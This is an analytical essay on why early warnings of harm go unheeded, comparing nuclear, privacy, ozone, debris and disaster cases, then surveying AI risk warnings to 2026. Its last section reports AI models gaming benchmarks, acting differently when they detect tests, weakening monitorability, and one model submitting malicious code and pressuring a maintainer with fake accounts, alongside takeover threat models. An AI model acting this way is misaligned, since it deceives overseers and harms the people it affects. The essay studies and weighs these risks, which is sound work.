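Parson concludes that a newly discovered mechanism of harm predicts delay better than a new technology does. This seems right, but a slow start need not end in failure. CFCs belong to one of the harder groups, yet governments dealt with them more successfully than with most technological harms. Parson sorted the cases after seeing how they turned out, so the scheme needs a test on risks whose outcomes are not yet known.

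### Kingdon and Birkland on focusing events, 1984 and 1997

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people in and around the American government about health and transport policy. His book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes problems, proposals and political moods as three streams that run separately most of the time. A disaster or an election can open a short "policy window" in which somebody may join the three. If no proposal is ready when the window opens, a warning may go unanswered.

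Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that a focusing event changes policy more when organised experts or campaigners are ready to use it. Both authors mainly blame institutions, which can deal with only a few problems at a time.

California's response to Hurricane Katrina, described by Healy and Malhotra (2009) in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, supports much of this account. Experts called the flood risk in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, seven months before Katrina flooded New Orleans. In 2006, after a campaign that cited Katrina, 64% of Californian voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control. Even in Los Angeles County, which would get little direct benefit, 67% voted in favour.

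The effect can fade quickly. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named levees and other flood protection among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two surveys asked slightly different questions, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the government began improving the city's levees and planned to finish in 1978. It postponed completion to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Hurricane Katrina hit.

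People can also draw the wrong lesson from a disaster. After a 1989 earthquake in California and Hurricane Andrew in 1992, critics attacked the government for helping victims badly. Federal disaster officials told Healy and Malhotra that this criticism was one reason for the growing emphasis on relief over preparedness. The theory's main weakness is that it is hard to apply in advance. Many disasters open no window, and people tend to call an event "focusing" only after it has changed something.

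### George and Holl on reluctant officials, and Bazerman and Watkins on predictable surprises

By 1997, people working to prevent wars already agreed that early warning was essential. George and Holl argued that year that receiving a warning is not enough, because an official who accepts it has to make difficult and expensive decisions, and so has a reason to doubt it or wait for more evidence. Meyer and Otto object that officials are sometimes right to doubt a warning.

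A warning may also seem ambiguous because people with reasons to encourage doubt have made it so. Sutcliffe (2014), in *Don't let early warnings on innovation arrive too late*, writes that companies sometimes "manufacture uncertainty" to delay action, although plenty of the uncertainty about new technologies is real. Parson considers most of the apparent scientific dispute over climate change an invention of people opposed to controls, since scientists have known the basic mechanism for over a century. Sutcliffe adds that warnings often come from people whose opinions companies and governments do not value.

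Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins tried to combine these explanations in *Predictable Surprises* (2004). They define a predictable surprise as an event that catches people unprepared even though they had all the information needed to foresee it. Their main examples are the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 and the collapse of Enron, an energy company that also paid its auditor for consulting. They blame people's wishful thinking and tendency to discount the future, organisations that scatter information among departments, and interest groups that block reform.

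The theory is broad enough to fit almost any disaster, which makes it hard to test. It is also prone to hindsight bias. Before September 2001, officials had received so many warnings of terrorism that they had become less sensitive to them. Anyone who knows about the attacks can pick out the accurate warnings, but officials had to judge them without that knowledge.

### Healy and Malhotra on voters, 2009

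Healy and Malhotra tested one explanation with much better data than the others had. They asked whether American voters reward a president's party for preparing for natural disasters or only for helping afterwards. They combined results from about 3,000 counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending records and a database of disaster damage. Relief spending included payments for lost crops and debris removal, while preparedness spending included flood control and earthquake planning.

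From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. The table gives spending per person in the three years before each election, in 2008 dollars.

| Election | Relief | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 |

The preparedness figures leave out grants to firefighters, most of which were for terrorism. Including them raises the 2004 figure to $3.55.

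Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself over time, so permanent differences between counties, such as exposure to hurricanes, could not produce the result. They also allowed for national swings, disaster damage and the county's previous vote for the president's party. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, that party gained about 0.8 percentage points, or roughly one vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes.

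They also estimated that spending 1% more on preparedness over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the extra spending, which cost $6.7 million, saved about $49.4 million in that cycle, or $7.37 per dollar. The benefits continue into later cycles but shrink as flood defences wear out, and money saved later is worth less today. Assuming 6% annual wear and a 4% interest rate, each dollar spent saves about $15 in total.

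The study's margin of error implies a 95% range of roughly $3 to $27 around the $15 figure, but even $3 is a good return on a dollar. The $15 is also an average, and the next project may be worth less if the government has already done the most urgent ones.

Several obvious explanations for the voters' behaviour did not fit. Voters ignored projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so confusion about which president deserved the credit was probably not the main cause. They also did not respond to especially large projects. They rewarded relief similarly over one year and over three, so they did not care only about the last year before an election.

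The best clue was that voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals but gave no detectable credit for relief that went to communities. Preparedness spending nearly always benefits a whole community. Only 0.4% of it went to individuals, too little to tell whether personal payments would have won votes.

The main reason for caution is that presidents do not hand out relief money at random. Counties that had supported the president's party received more of it, and although Healy and Malhotra adjusted for past votes, they could not rule out every other difference between counties. Relief also does not always win votes. The government sent more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast after Katrina, but the president's party still lost heavily in 2006 and 2008.

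### An official's incentives, worked through

Suppose a flood barrier costs $100 million and lasts 50 years. Each year there is a 2% chance of a flood that would do $1 billion of damage without the barrier. The barrier therefore prevents an average of $20 million of damage a year, or $1 billion over its life, which is ten times its cost if we ignore interest.

A mayor with four years left in office gets the blame for the whole $100 million cost, but gets credit only if a flood comes before the term ends. The chance of at least one flood in four years is about 8%, and the average damage prevented in that time is $80 million. The mayor can therefore expect more blame than credit, and does better by not building.

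More generally, let *L* be the number of years the barrier lasts, *T* the number of years the mayor has left in office, and *s* the share of credit voters give for prevented damage. The mayor gains only if the barrier is worth more than *L*/(*sT*) times its cost.

| Years left in office | Credit from voters | How many times its cost the barrier must be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Full | 12.5 |
| 8 | Full | 6.25 |
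| 4 | Half | 25 |
| 4 | None | No value is high enough |

A longer term would persuade this mayor to build if voters gave full credit for it. But Healy and Malhotra's results suggest that American voters gave almost none. If so, a longer term would not help. A mayor who builds nothing may even gain votes by handing out relief after the flood.

### Do voters really not care about prevention?

Recent research offers a less pessimistic view of voters. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a study by Bechtel and Mannino of how disaster experience and policy knowledge affect support for preparedness. People who had lived through more disasters were no more willing to pay for preparedness. Opposition came mainly from people who were uninformed or mistaken about its advantages over relief. These findings suggest that experiencing disasters is not enough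 to build public support, but that a better message could help.

Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) also studied politicians. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* explains that legislators typically think the public prefers relief, but voters are more interested in preparedness than legislators assume. If so, officials who misjudge voters are partly at fault.

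These findings don't necessarily contradict Healy and Malhotra, because people can support preparedness when a researcher asks about it and still forget it when they vote. A programme from the late 1990s suggests that governments can make prevention more visible. Project Impact gave 57 American communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters with local businesses. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, did about 1.9 percentage points better in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, since the counties may have differed in other ways. The next administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day an earthquake struck near Seattle. The programme had reportedly helped to limit the damage from that earthquake.

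## Poor foresight or failure to act: the cases compared

Failure to act limited the responses to nuclear waste, privacy and orbital debris more than poor foresight did. The judgement is less clear for the atomic bomb, because nobody had a remedy that both governments could safely start. Governments responded best to the ozone warning, even though it was badly wrong about timing and scale, which counts against the idea that better forecasts are the answer.

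### Rating the warnings and the responses

The table shows how the early warnings rate on the five questions, then on the four stages between a warning and an averted harm. The "Accurate" rating combines harm, mechanism, timing and scale.

| | Harm | Mechanism | Timing | Scale | Remedy | Accurate | Believed | Adopted | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No | – |
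| Waste | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Privacy | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Ozone | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debris | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |

These are judgements, and a reasonable person could move several of them by a step.

The scientists who warned about the bomb were specific about everything except the size of the arms race, but their proposed remedies didn't settle who would disarm first. American leaders took the danger seriously, but they believed Groves's later estimate of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb, and without a treaty they had no agreement to carry out.

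Hatch's warning fits liquid waste better than spent fuel. He expected more damage by now than has occurred, and he greatly underestimated how long the danger will last. Officials believed the warning, and burial was a workable remedy, but Congress weakened its own law in 1987 and the repository never opened.

Those who warned about privacy identified the main harms years before the largest losses of data, but they mostly expected the threat to come from a single government computer. They overestimated state control and did not foresee how much data people would give to advertisers. Congress accepted the warning but regulated only some industries and federal files, with a loose exception for "routine uses" of those files.

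Molina and Rowland correctly identified the harm and the remedy but understood only part of the chemistry. The worst ozone loss came much sooner and was far larger than they expected. Governments still adopted a treaty and mostly enforced it.

Kessler and Cour-Palais were roughly right about when satellites would collide and how often, although explosions still produce more debris than collisions do. Their remedy did not deal with the objects already in orbit. Officials came to believe the warning, but the guidelines that followed are mostly not binding, and many operators do not meet them.

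If each "yes" on the five questions is worth one point and each "partly" half a point, debris scores 4, the bomb and privacy 3.5 each, waste 3 and ozone 2.5. Ozone got the fullest response despite having the lowest score. Five cases with equally weighted questions are weak evidence, but the result suggests that better forecasts would not have been enough.

### Same knowledge, different results

The best evidence that the main problem was a failure to act comes from places that had the same knowledge as the United States but acted differently. Finland and Sweden had no better science of waste disposal, and their rock was less convenient. Sweden, and later the European Union, passed general privacy laws based on principles much like those that Congress applied only to the government. If poor foresight had been the main obstacle, it should have stopped them too.

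These countries also differ from the United States in size, law and veto points. Sweden did better in both comparisons and in Immergut's study of health insurance, where its government could count on parliament. All three results may partly reflect Sweden's political system, so the two comparisons are not fully independent.

The number of veto points does not explain the difference over nuclear waste, though. A Finnish municipality can refuse a repository outright, and a Swedish one nearly always can, whereas Congress overrode Nevada's veto. Size is harder to rule out as an explanation. Most other countries with nuclear waste are also far behind Finland, so the American delay is closer to normal than a comparison with Finland and Sweden suggests.

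But most of these differences are reasons why people who knew enough did not act. They leave open which obstacle mattered most, but none of them is a lack of foresight. The exception is a remedy that works only in certain places. If the Nordic approach cannot work in a large federation with waste in 39 states, the United States had a geological remedy but no political one, and its failure to act would be partly a failure of foresight.

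Comparisons within the United States avoid much of this problem, because the country's size and constitution stay the same. The 1973 advisory committee wanted one privacy code for government and business, but Congress applied it only to the government. After 1981, NASA stopped its Delta rocket stages from exploding, but in 1985 the Air Force destroyed a satellite despite NASA's forecast of the debris. In 1978 the government banned CFCs in spray cans but still allowed them in refrigerators. This last example is the weakest, because refrigerators had no good substitute for CFCs yet. In the other two, the same knowledge was available in both cases, and the difference was who would have to pay or give something up.

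### What the warnings missed

Reading down the table's columns makes foresight look worse. The warnings nearly always got the harm right, but only the bomb warnings get a clear "yes" for mechanism. This matters because people tend to act on the mechanism they have heard about. In the 1960s Congress helped stop a central data bank but left agencies free to go on matching their separate files, which was the danger Baran had described.

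Many of the warnings also included little about who would object. Hatch and the Academy's 1957 committee concentrated on the waste and the rock, but the decisive opposition came from state governments. Bohr called for international control without explaining how inspectors would get into the Soviet Union. Westin did better, warning in 1974 that organisations would soon find their systems too expensive to change. A legislator who completely believed the geologists and physicists would still have had much of the political work to do, though it may be unfair to expect scientists to solve a political problem.

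### How accurate are long-range forecasts?

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, reports that a panel judged about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication correct, but no more than half in any other field. The panel rated the forecast of "pervasive business use of computers" highly and the forecast of human hibernation poorly.

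Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, puts the forecasts' overall success rate at about 45%. Kahn and Wiener, who wrote the book, had said they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates, so they seem to have been badly overconfident.

Other studies produced very different figures, largely because they used different tests. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, scored 81 forecasts from the 1990s and summarised earlier work, including a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, describes how the consultancy Arb Research scored predictions made at least 30 years ahead by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

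| Forecasts | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener, for 2000 | Average rating from a panel of eight | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues, up to 10 years ahead | Event occurred close to the predicted date | 38 to 39% |
| Fye and colleagues, 11 years or more ahead | Same | 14% |
| Military technology, for 2020 | A tested prototype existed anywhere, with partial credit | 76% |
| Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein | Scorers judged the prediction correct | 44%, 47% and 32% |

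Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as correct only if its error was within 30% of the time it looked ahead. Bush and Conant's forecast would pass this test. They expected the Soviet Union to take four years to build an atomic bomb, which allows an error of 1.2 years, and they were off by about 0.9 years. The 1978 debris model would fail, although its warning is still one of the most useful on record. It implied a catastrophic collision around 2000, which allows an error of 6.6 years, and the collision came in 2009.

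The military figure is generous in other ways. Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' qualifications, used only US Army employees as judges, and published two years before the forecasts came due. They also admit that they did not count technologies that appeared without being forecast. This omission is serious for warnings, because someone can be right about 76% of the dangers on a list that leaves out the worst one.

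Arb's results may help explain why warnings so often get the harm right and the mechanism wrong. Leaving out ambiguous cases, the three writers were right in 110 of 216 predictions about what technology would be able to do (51%), and in 61 of 173 about how it would affect the economy or culture (35%). Clarke made most of the predictions, but all three did better on the technology itself. Similarly, people in the 1960s foresaw powerful computers more easily than free services paid for by advertising.

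Slow, cumulative trends seem easier to forecast. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, checked forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. By their figures, if one country later got nuclear weapons and another did not, specialists' 25-year forecasts would rank the first as more likely to get them about 97% of the time, and generalists' forecasts about 89%. Specialists had no advantage in forecasting changes to national borders.

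Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly. Their samples were small, and they note that anyone could see that Pakistan was more likely than Ireland to become a nuclear power. Their results are still mildly encouraging for warnings about waste, debris and CFCs, which all accumulate gradually.

Forecasters can also expect too little change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who made forecasts in 2022. Experts and "superforecasters", who have proven forecasting records, were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, but both groups underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that on three tests, language models reached scores to which experts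 had assigned a 21 to 44% chance and superforecasters only 7 to 20%.

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) concluded that past forecasting exercises are very hard to learn from. Many forecasts are too vague to check. One from 1964 predicted that weather forecasts would become "reliable" between 1972 and 1988 without defining the word. Few forecasters stated probabilities. Researchers can seldom compare the forecasters' results with those of a simple method, such as extending a trend, so they usually cannot tell how difficult the forecasts were.

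A further doubt concerns harms that nobody foresees. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine a century of change, starting in 1925, compressed into ten years. They argue that many of the major challenges were "not even close to foreseeable", even for someone trying hard. They refer readers to Arb's scoring of the three writers, whose record Karnofsky considers fairly respectable. The scoring cannot show whether those challenges were foreseeable, because it counts predictions that came true and not developments that everyone missed.

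MacAskill and Moorhouse are probably right about harms from technologies that don't exist yet. In 1925 nobody was selling CFCs or launching satellites, so nobody could have given a useful warning about either. All five warnings in the table were about things that people had already built or were building.

### The problem with choosing famous failures

People remember the warnings about the bomb, waste, privacy and debris partly because the warnings were good and the response was poor. Anyone who chooses cases for that reason will nearly always find a failure to act rather than poor foresight.

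Suppose people give 1,000 warnings, of which 700 are wrong. Governments act on 200 of the 300 accurate warnings and prevent those harms, but ignore the other 100. Another 400 harms occur without any warning. A historian who studies only ignored warnings that came true will find a failure to act in every case, even though governments ignored only a third of the accurate warnings and failure to act explains only 100 of the 500 harms that occurred.

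The same bias affects the choice of witnesses within a case. Baran and Bush stand out now because they were right, but officials at the time also heard from people like Groves and had to decide whom to believe. Adding the ozone case and the false alarms to the comparison reduces this bias, although people remember those for their outcomes too.

A proper test would need two random samples. For the first, researchers could list every warning about a technology in, say, thirty years of congressional testimony and pick 200 at random. Judges who did not know the outcomes would rate how specific each warning was, and others would then check what happened. If 30% proved accurate, the margin of error would be about six percentage points. Only about 60 warnings would be accurate, so the share of those that led to action would be uncertain by up to 13 points. The second sample would be drawn from harms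 that occurred, and researchers would search for earlier warnings of each.

Even this would not settle cases like the year 2000 bug, where a successful response and a false alarm look the same. Muehlhauser would prefer experiments designed in advance, but they would take at least ten years to produce results.

The selection problem mainly affects estimates of how common failures to act are. It affects the comparison between Sweden and the United States much less, because both countries had access to the same knowledge.

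### The weakest stage in each case

| | Weakest stage | Confidence | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb | Adoption | Low | Stalin might have refused any plan, and American leaders also misjudged the date |
| Waste | Carrying out | High | Congress's change of 1987 could count as a failure of adoption |
| Privacy | Adoption | Fairly high | A remedy based on consent might not have restrained companies |
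| Ozone | Accuracy | High | Adoption also took thirteen years |
| Debris | Adoption | Moderate | Operators also comply poorly with the guidelines that exist |

Disbelief was not the main obstacle in any of these cases, although Betts found that leaders' disbelief was the main problem in military surprises. Disbelief did real damage in the case of the bomb, where secrecy protected a bad estimate from scrutiny. In the other cases, officials came to accept the warning, sometimes after years of doubt, but finding people willing to pay for a remedy or live next to it was harder.

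Better foresight might have helped most with the bomb, because a plan that never left either side badly exposed would have removed one good reason to refuse it.

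## Warnings of catastrophic AI risk and how well founded they are, 1951 to 2026

People have warned for 75 years of catastrophic AI risk, the risk that advanced AI causes mass death or an irreversible loss of human control. No such catastrophe has happened, so historians cannot yet compare these warnings with what followed, as they can with the warnings about ozone and debris. But researchers can already check some of the smaller predictions that came with the AI warnings.

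### From Turing to the Hinton Lectures

The British mathematician Alan Turing gave one of the earliest serious warnings in 1951. In the lecture *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he argued that machines able to learn would soon surpass people, partly because they would not die and could become smarter by talking to one another. He said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

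Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician, warned in the journal *Science* in 1960 that a machine might pursue exactly the goal people gave it, which might not be what they really wanted, and act too fast for them to step in. Arthur Samuel, whose draughts program had learned to beat him, replied that a machine has no will and only carries out its programmers' intentions. This did not fully answer Wiener, because a machine could pursue a badly chosen goal without having a will.

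In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good added the idea of an "intelligence explosion". A machine better than any person at all intellectual work could design a still better machine, which could do the same again. Good thought human survival depended on building such a machine soon, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the fullest version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, because both help it reach the goal. If its goal conflicts with what people want, it also has a reason to behave well until people can no longer stop it, so good behaviour in tests would prove little.

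In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not explain how AI might cause extinction, which probably made it easier to sign. The second International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts published in February 2026, was more cautious and concluded that existing systems could not yet cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant abilities.

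The most urgent warning came in November 2026 at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, as Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'*. He blamed training that rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks, said at the same event that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.

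Christiano defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and running the world, with anyone who tried to stop them as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He said such systems could recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between governments, companies and the public (quoted in Gibbs 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). People might then be unable to tell whether AI or its owners were causing the trouble.

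| Warning | Harm | When | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1951 | Machines take control | Within a thousand years, if at all | None beyond turning off the power |
| Wiener, 1960 | Machines carry out the wrong goals | No date | Make sure of the goal first |
| Good, 1965 | People cannot control a cleverer machine | Such a machine probably before 2000 | Make it docile |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Superintelligence displaces or kills humanity | Surveys gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 | Solve the control problem first |
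| Statement, 2023 | Extinction | No date | None |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Loss of control, among other harms | Experts disagree | Several layers of safeguards |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover | High risk by late 2029 | Pause work on algorithms until security improves |

Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which might take six to twelve months. He thinks their security is so weak that if one company slowed down for safety, a rival could steal its methods and race ahead. He sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation but was speaking for himself, and he admits that few people share this view, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). Hinton wants the public to understand the dangers and put pressure on politicians (Goldberg, 2026).

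### Predictions that researchers can already check

The early predictions set dates that were too soon. Good's ultraintelligent machine did not arrive in the twentieth century. Turing expected that by 2000 people would find it very hard to tell a machine's answers from a person's, and that took about 25 years longer.

Wiener's mechanism has held up much better. AI models now often game their grading, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to speed up a program. The model did an unusual amount of work outside the part that the test timed, so its score improved more than the program did. Reward hacking may be becoming less common, though. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic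 models cheat far less. On peralice's benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and the next-best model about 30%.

A falling rate of cheating is reassuring only if models behave the same way when nobody is testing them. On a task where Fable 5.2 often cheated, peralice added a line to the instructions saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%. With the previous version of Fable, the same line reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

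Anthropic's audits suggest something similar about Claude Mythos 5.2, a sister model. In 43% of the transcripts, reviewers found internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticises the company for not estimating whether this awareness made the behaviour look better or worse. Chow (2026) writes in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost never noticing tests to nearly matching American models within months.

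In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and a false description moved its performance in the opposite direction from a true one. This looks more like models misjudging what the testers want than hiding bad intentions. The results may not conflict with peralice's, because the line peralice added also revealed what the benchmark measured.

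Developers commonly use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning, and to block anything harmful. In May 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute warned that this kind of oversight was likely to erode. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties such oversight depends on were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The institute was assessing its own forecast, and seven months is a short time, but few of the older warnings included a prediction that anyone could check so soon.

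All this supports part of the mechanism Wiener and Bostrom described, but it is much weaker evidence that a catastrophe will follow. A model that cheats on a coding test acts as if it were pursuing a score, which is very different from seeking power. Christiano's main example, from a test in July 2026, is closer to seeking power. An Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, although no real harm resulted, according to the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

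A hypothetical example shows how much such evidence should change someone's estimate. Suppose an observer gives a 10% chance to the view that advanced AI will try to take over unless people find a way to prevent it. If that view is right, the chance that today's models would show some cheating and test awareness is, say, 95%. If it is wrong, the chance is still, say, 60%, because any system trained on an imperfect score will learn some shortcuts. Seeing both behaviors should then raise the observer's estimate from 10% to about 15%.

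Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the danger from the company's current models is low. It rates the expected harm from known misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) as low, and calls severe, pervasive and still unknown misalignment "very unlikely". But its listed limitations include that models may notice they are being tested more often than Anthropic believes, and that their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow.

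### How likely do forecasters think it is?

Hadshar describes how the 80 experts and 89 superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. At the end, they still disagreed widely about AI. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave about 2%. The table compares their extinction estimates with more recent figures.

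| Source | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Same | 3% |
| Hinton, 2026 | Human extinction | 10% is "not unreasonable" |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover within a year | About 10% |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover within three years, at full speed | About 50% |

Hinton's figure comes from Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Christiano's numbers are not estimates of extinction, because a takeover might not kill everyone.

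Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025, and superforecasters 2.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). AI systems reached it in July 2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall. Judging them by the Olympiad alone would therefore be misleading, since someone who had trusted them equally would now favour the experts by almost four to one. Underestimating progress also doesn't show that they underestimated the danger, which depends on both when capable AI arrives and how it behaves.

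A larger panel has since come to expect more from AI, but slowly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists forecast when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. The institute defined AGI as a reasonably cheap system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happened, a median date of 2050, which implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050. Superforecasters gave a median date of 2047.

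These dates may be too late. In the same survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, experts forecast that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. Superforecasters said 3.5 hours. On 8 May the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model, which was close to both forecasts with more than seven months of the year left.

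*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about. By contrast, Christiano sees perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down, and a 10% chance of a takeover. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these estimates imply at least a 30% chance that a superintelligence, once built, takes over.

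One argument for taking Christiano seriously is that he used to be less worried. According to Semafor, he had long expected that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. But he is one person, and nobody has compared the accuracy of a long series of his forecasts with that of a panel's.

It will also take time to find out whether Christiano is right. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that his figures are correct and that the risk is close to zero. One year without a takeover should lower the observer's confidence in the figures only from 50% to 47%, and three years of full-speed AI development without one should lower it to 33%. If developers slow down, three years without a takeover will be even weaker evidence against his figures. Similarly, the lack of major computer failures at the start of 2000 was weak evidence against the Y2K warnings, because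 programmers had repaired many systems beforehand.

### The sceptics and their critics

The best-known sceptical argument accepts that AI is important. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, counts even electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They argue that a company would not trust an AI system with important decisions until it had done well on smaller jobs, and that a system that took its instructions too literally would fail at that stage.

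In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think that people and organisations will determine how fast society changes. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They accuse many AI executives of ignoring such bottlenecks, and are surprised that some of the industry's fiercest critics also ignore them when treating slowing AI down as the main way to stay safe.

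They also doubt that an intelligence explosion is close. AI has improved fastest at tasks where success is easy to verify, and most tests of whether it could automate AI research use tasks of that kind, though real research is more open-ended. When Kapoor and colleagues had leading AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, so evidence could change their view.

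They expect capable models to remain widely available, so they think society cannot rely on every developer aligning every model, or on keeping the models out of the wrong hands. They think it needs many defences, and above all resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. But they don't want to protect every existing institution from change, and they criticise people who treat the status quo as a goal in itself.

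The sceptics' strongest argument is the one about research. Constantin reports that hundreds of mathematical results from AI systems in about a month helped to change Christiano's mind. But mathematical proofs are easy to verify, and the sceptics already accept that AI is progressing rapidly on tasks of that kind. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, partly agrees with the sceptics. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says he has argued for the past year and a half that AI models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive.

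The argument about bottlenecks works better for the economy than for a takeover. A clinical trial delays a new drug because the company obeys the regulator, whereas an AI system trying to escape human control would not seek regulatory approval. It would still be limited by its need for computers, electricity and probably human help, but laws and professional habits would slow it much less. The point about smaller jobs is also less reliable now that some models behave differently when they detect what a test measures. Hsu and Arnesen found that models did better in real use than in tests, which supports the sceptics on this point.

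Published replies to the November essay have so far been few and mild. The consultant Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, mostly agrees, but points out that organisations that redesign themselves quickly may remove controls and later regret it. The earlier essay met stronger opposition. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks it is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may explain its popularity but doesn't show that it is wrong.

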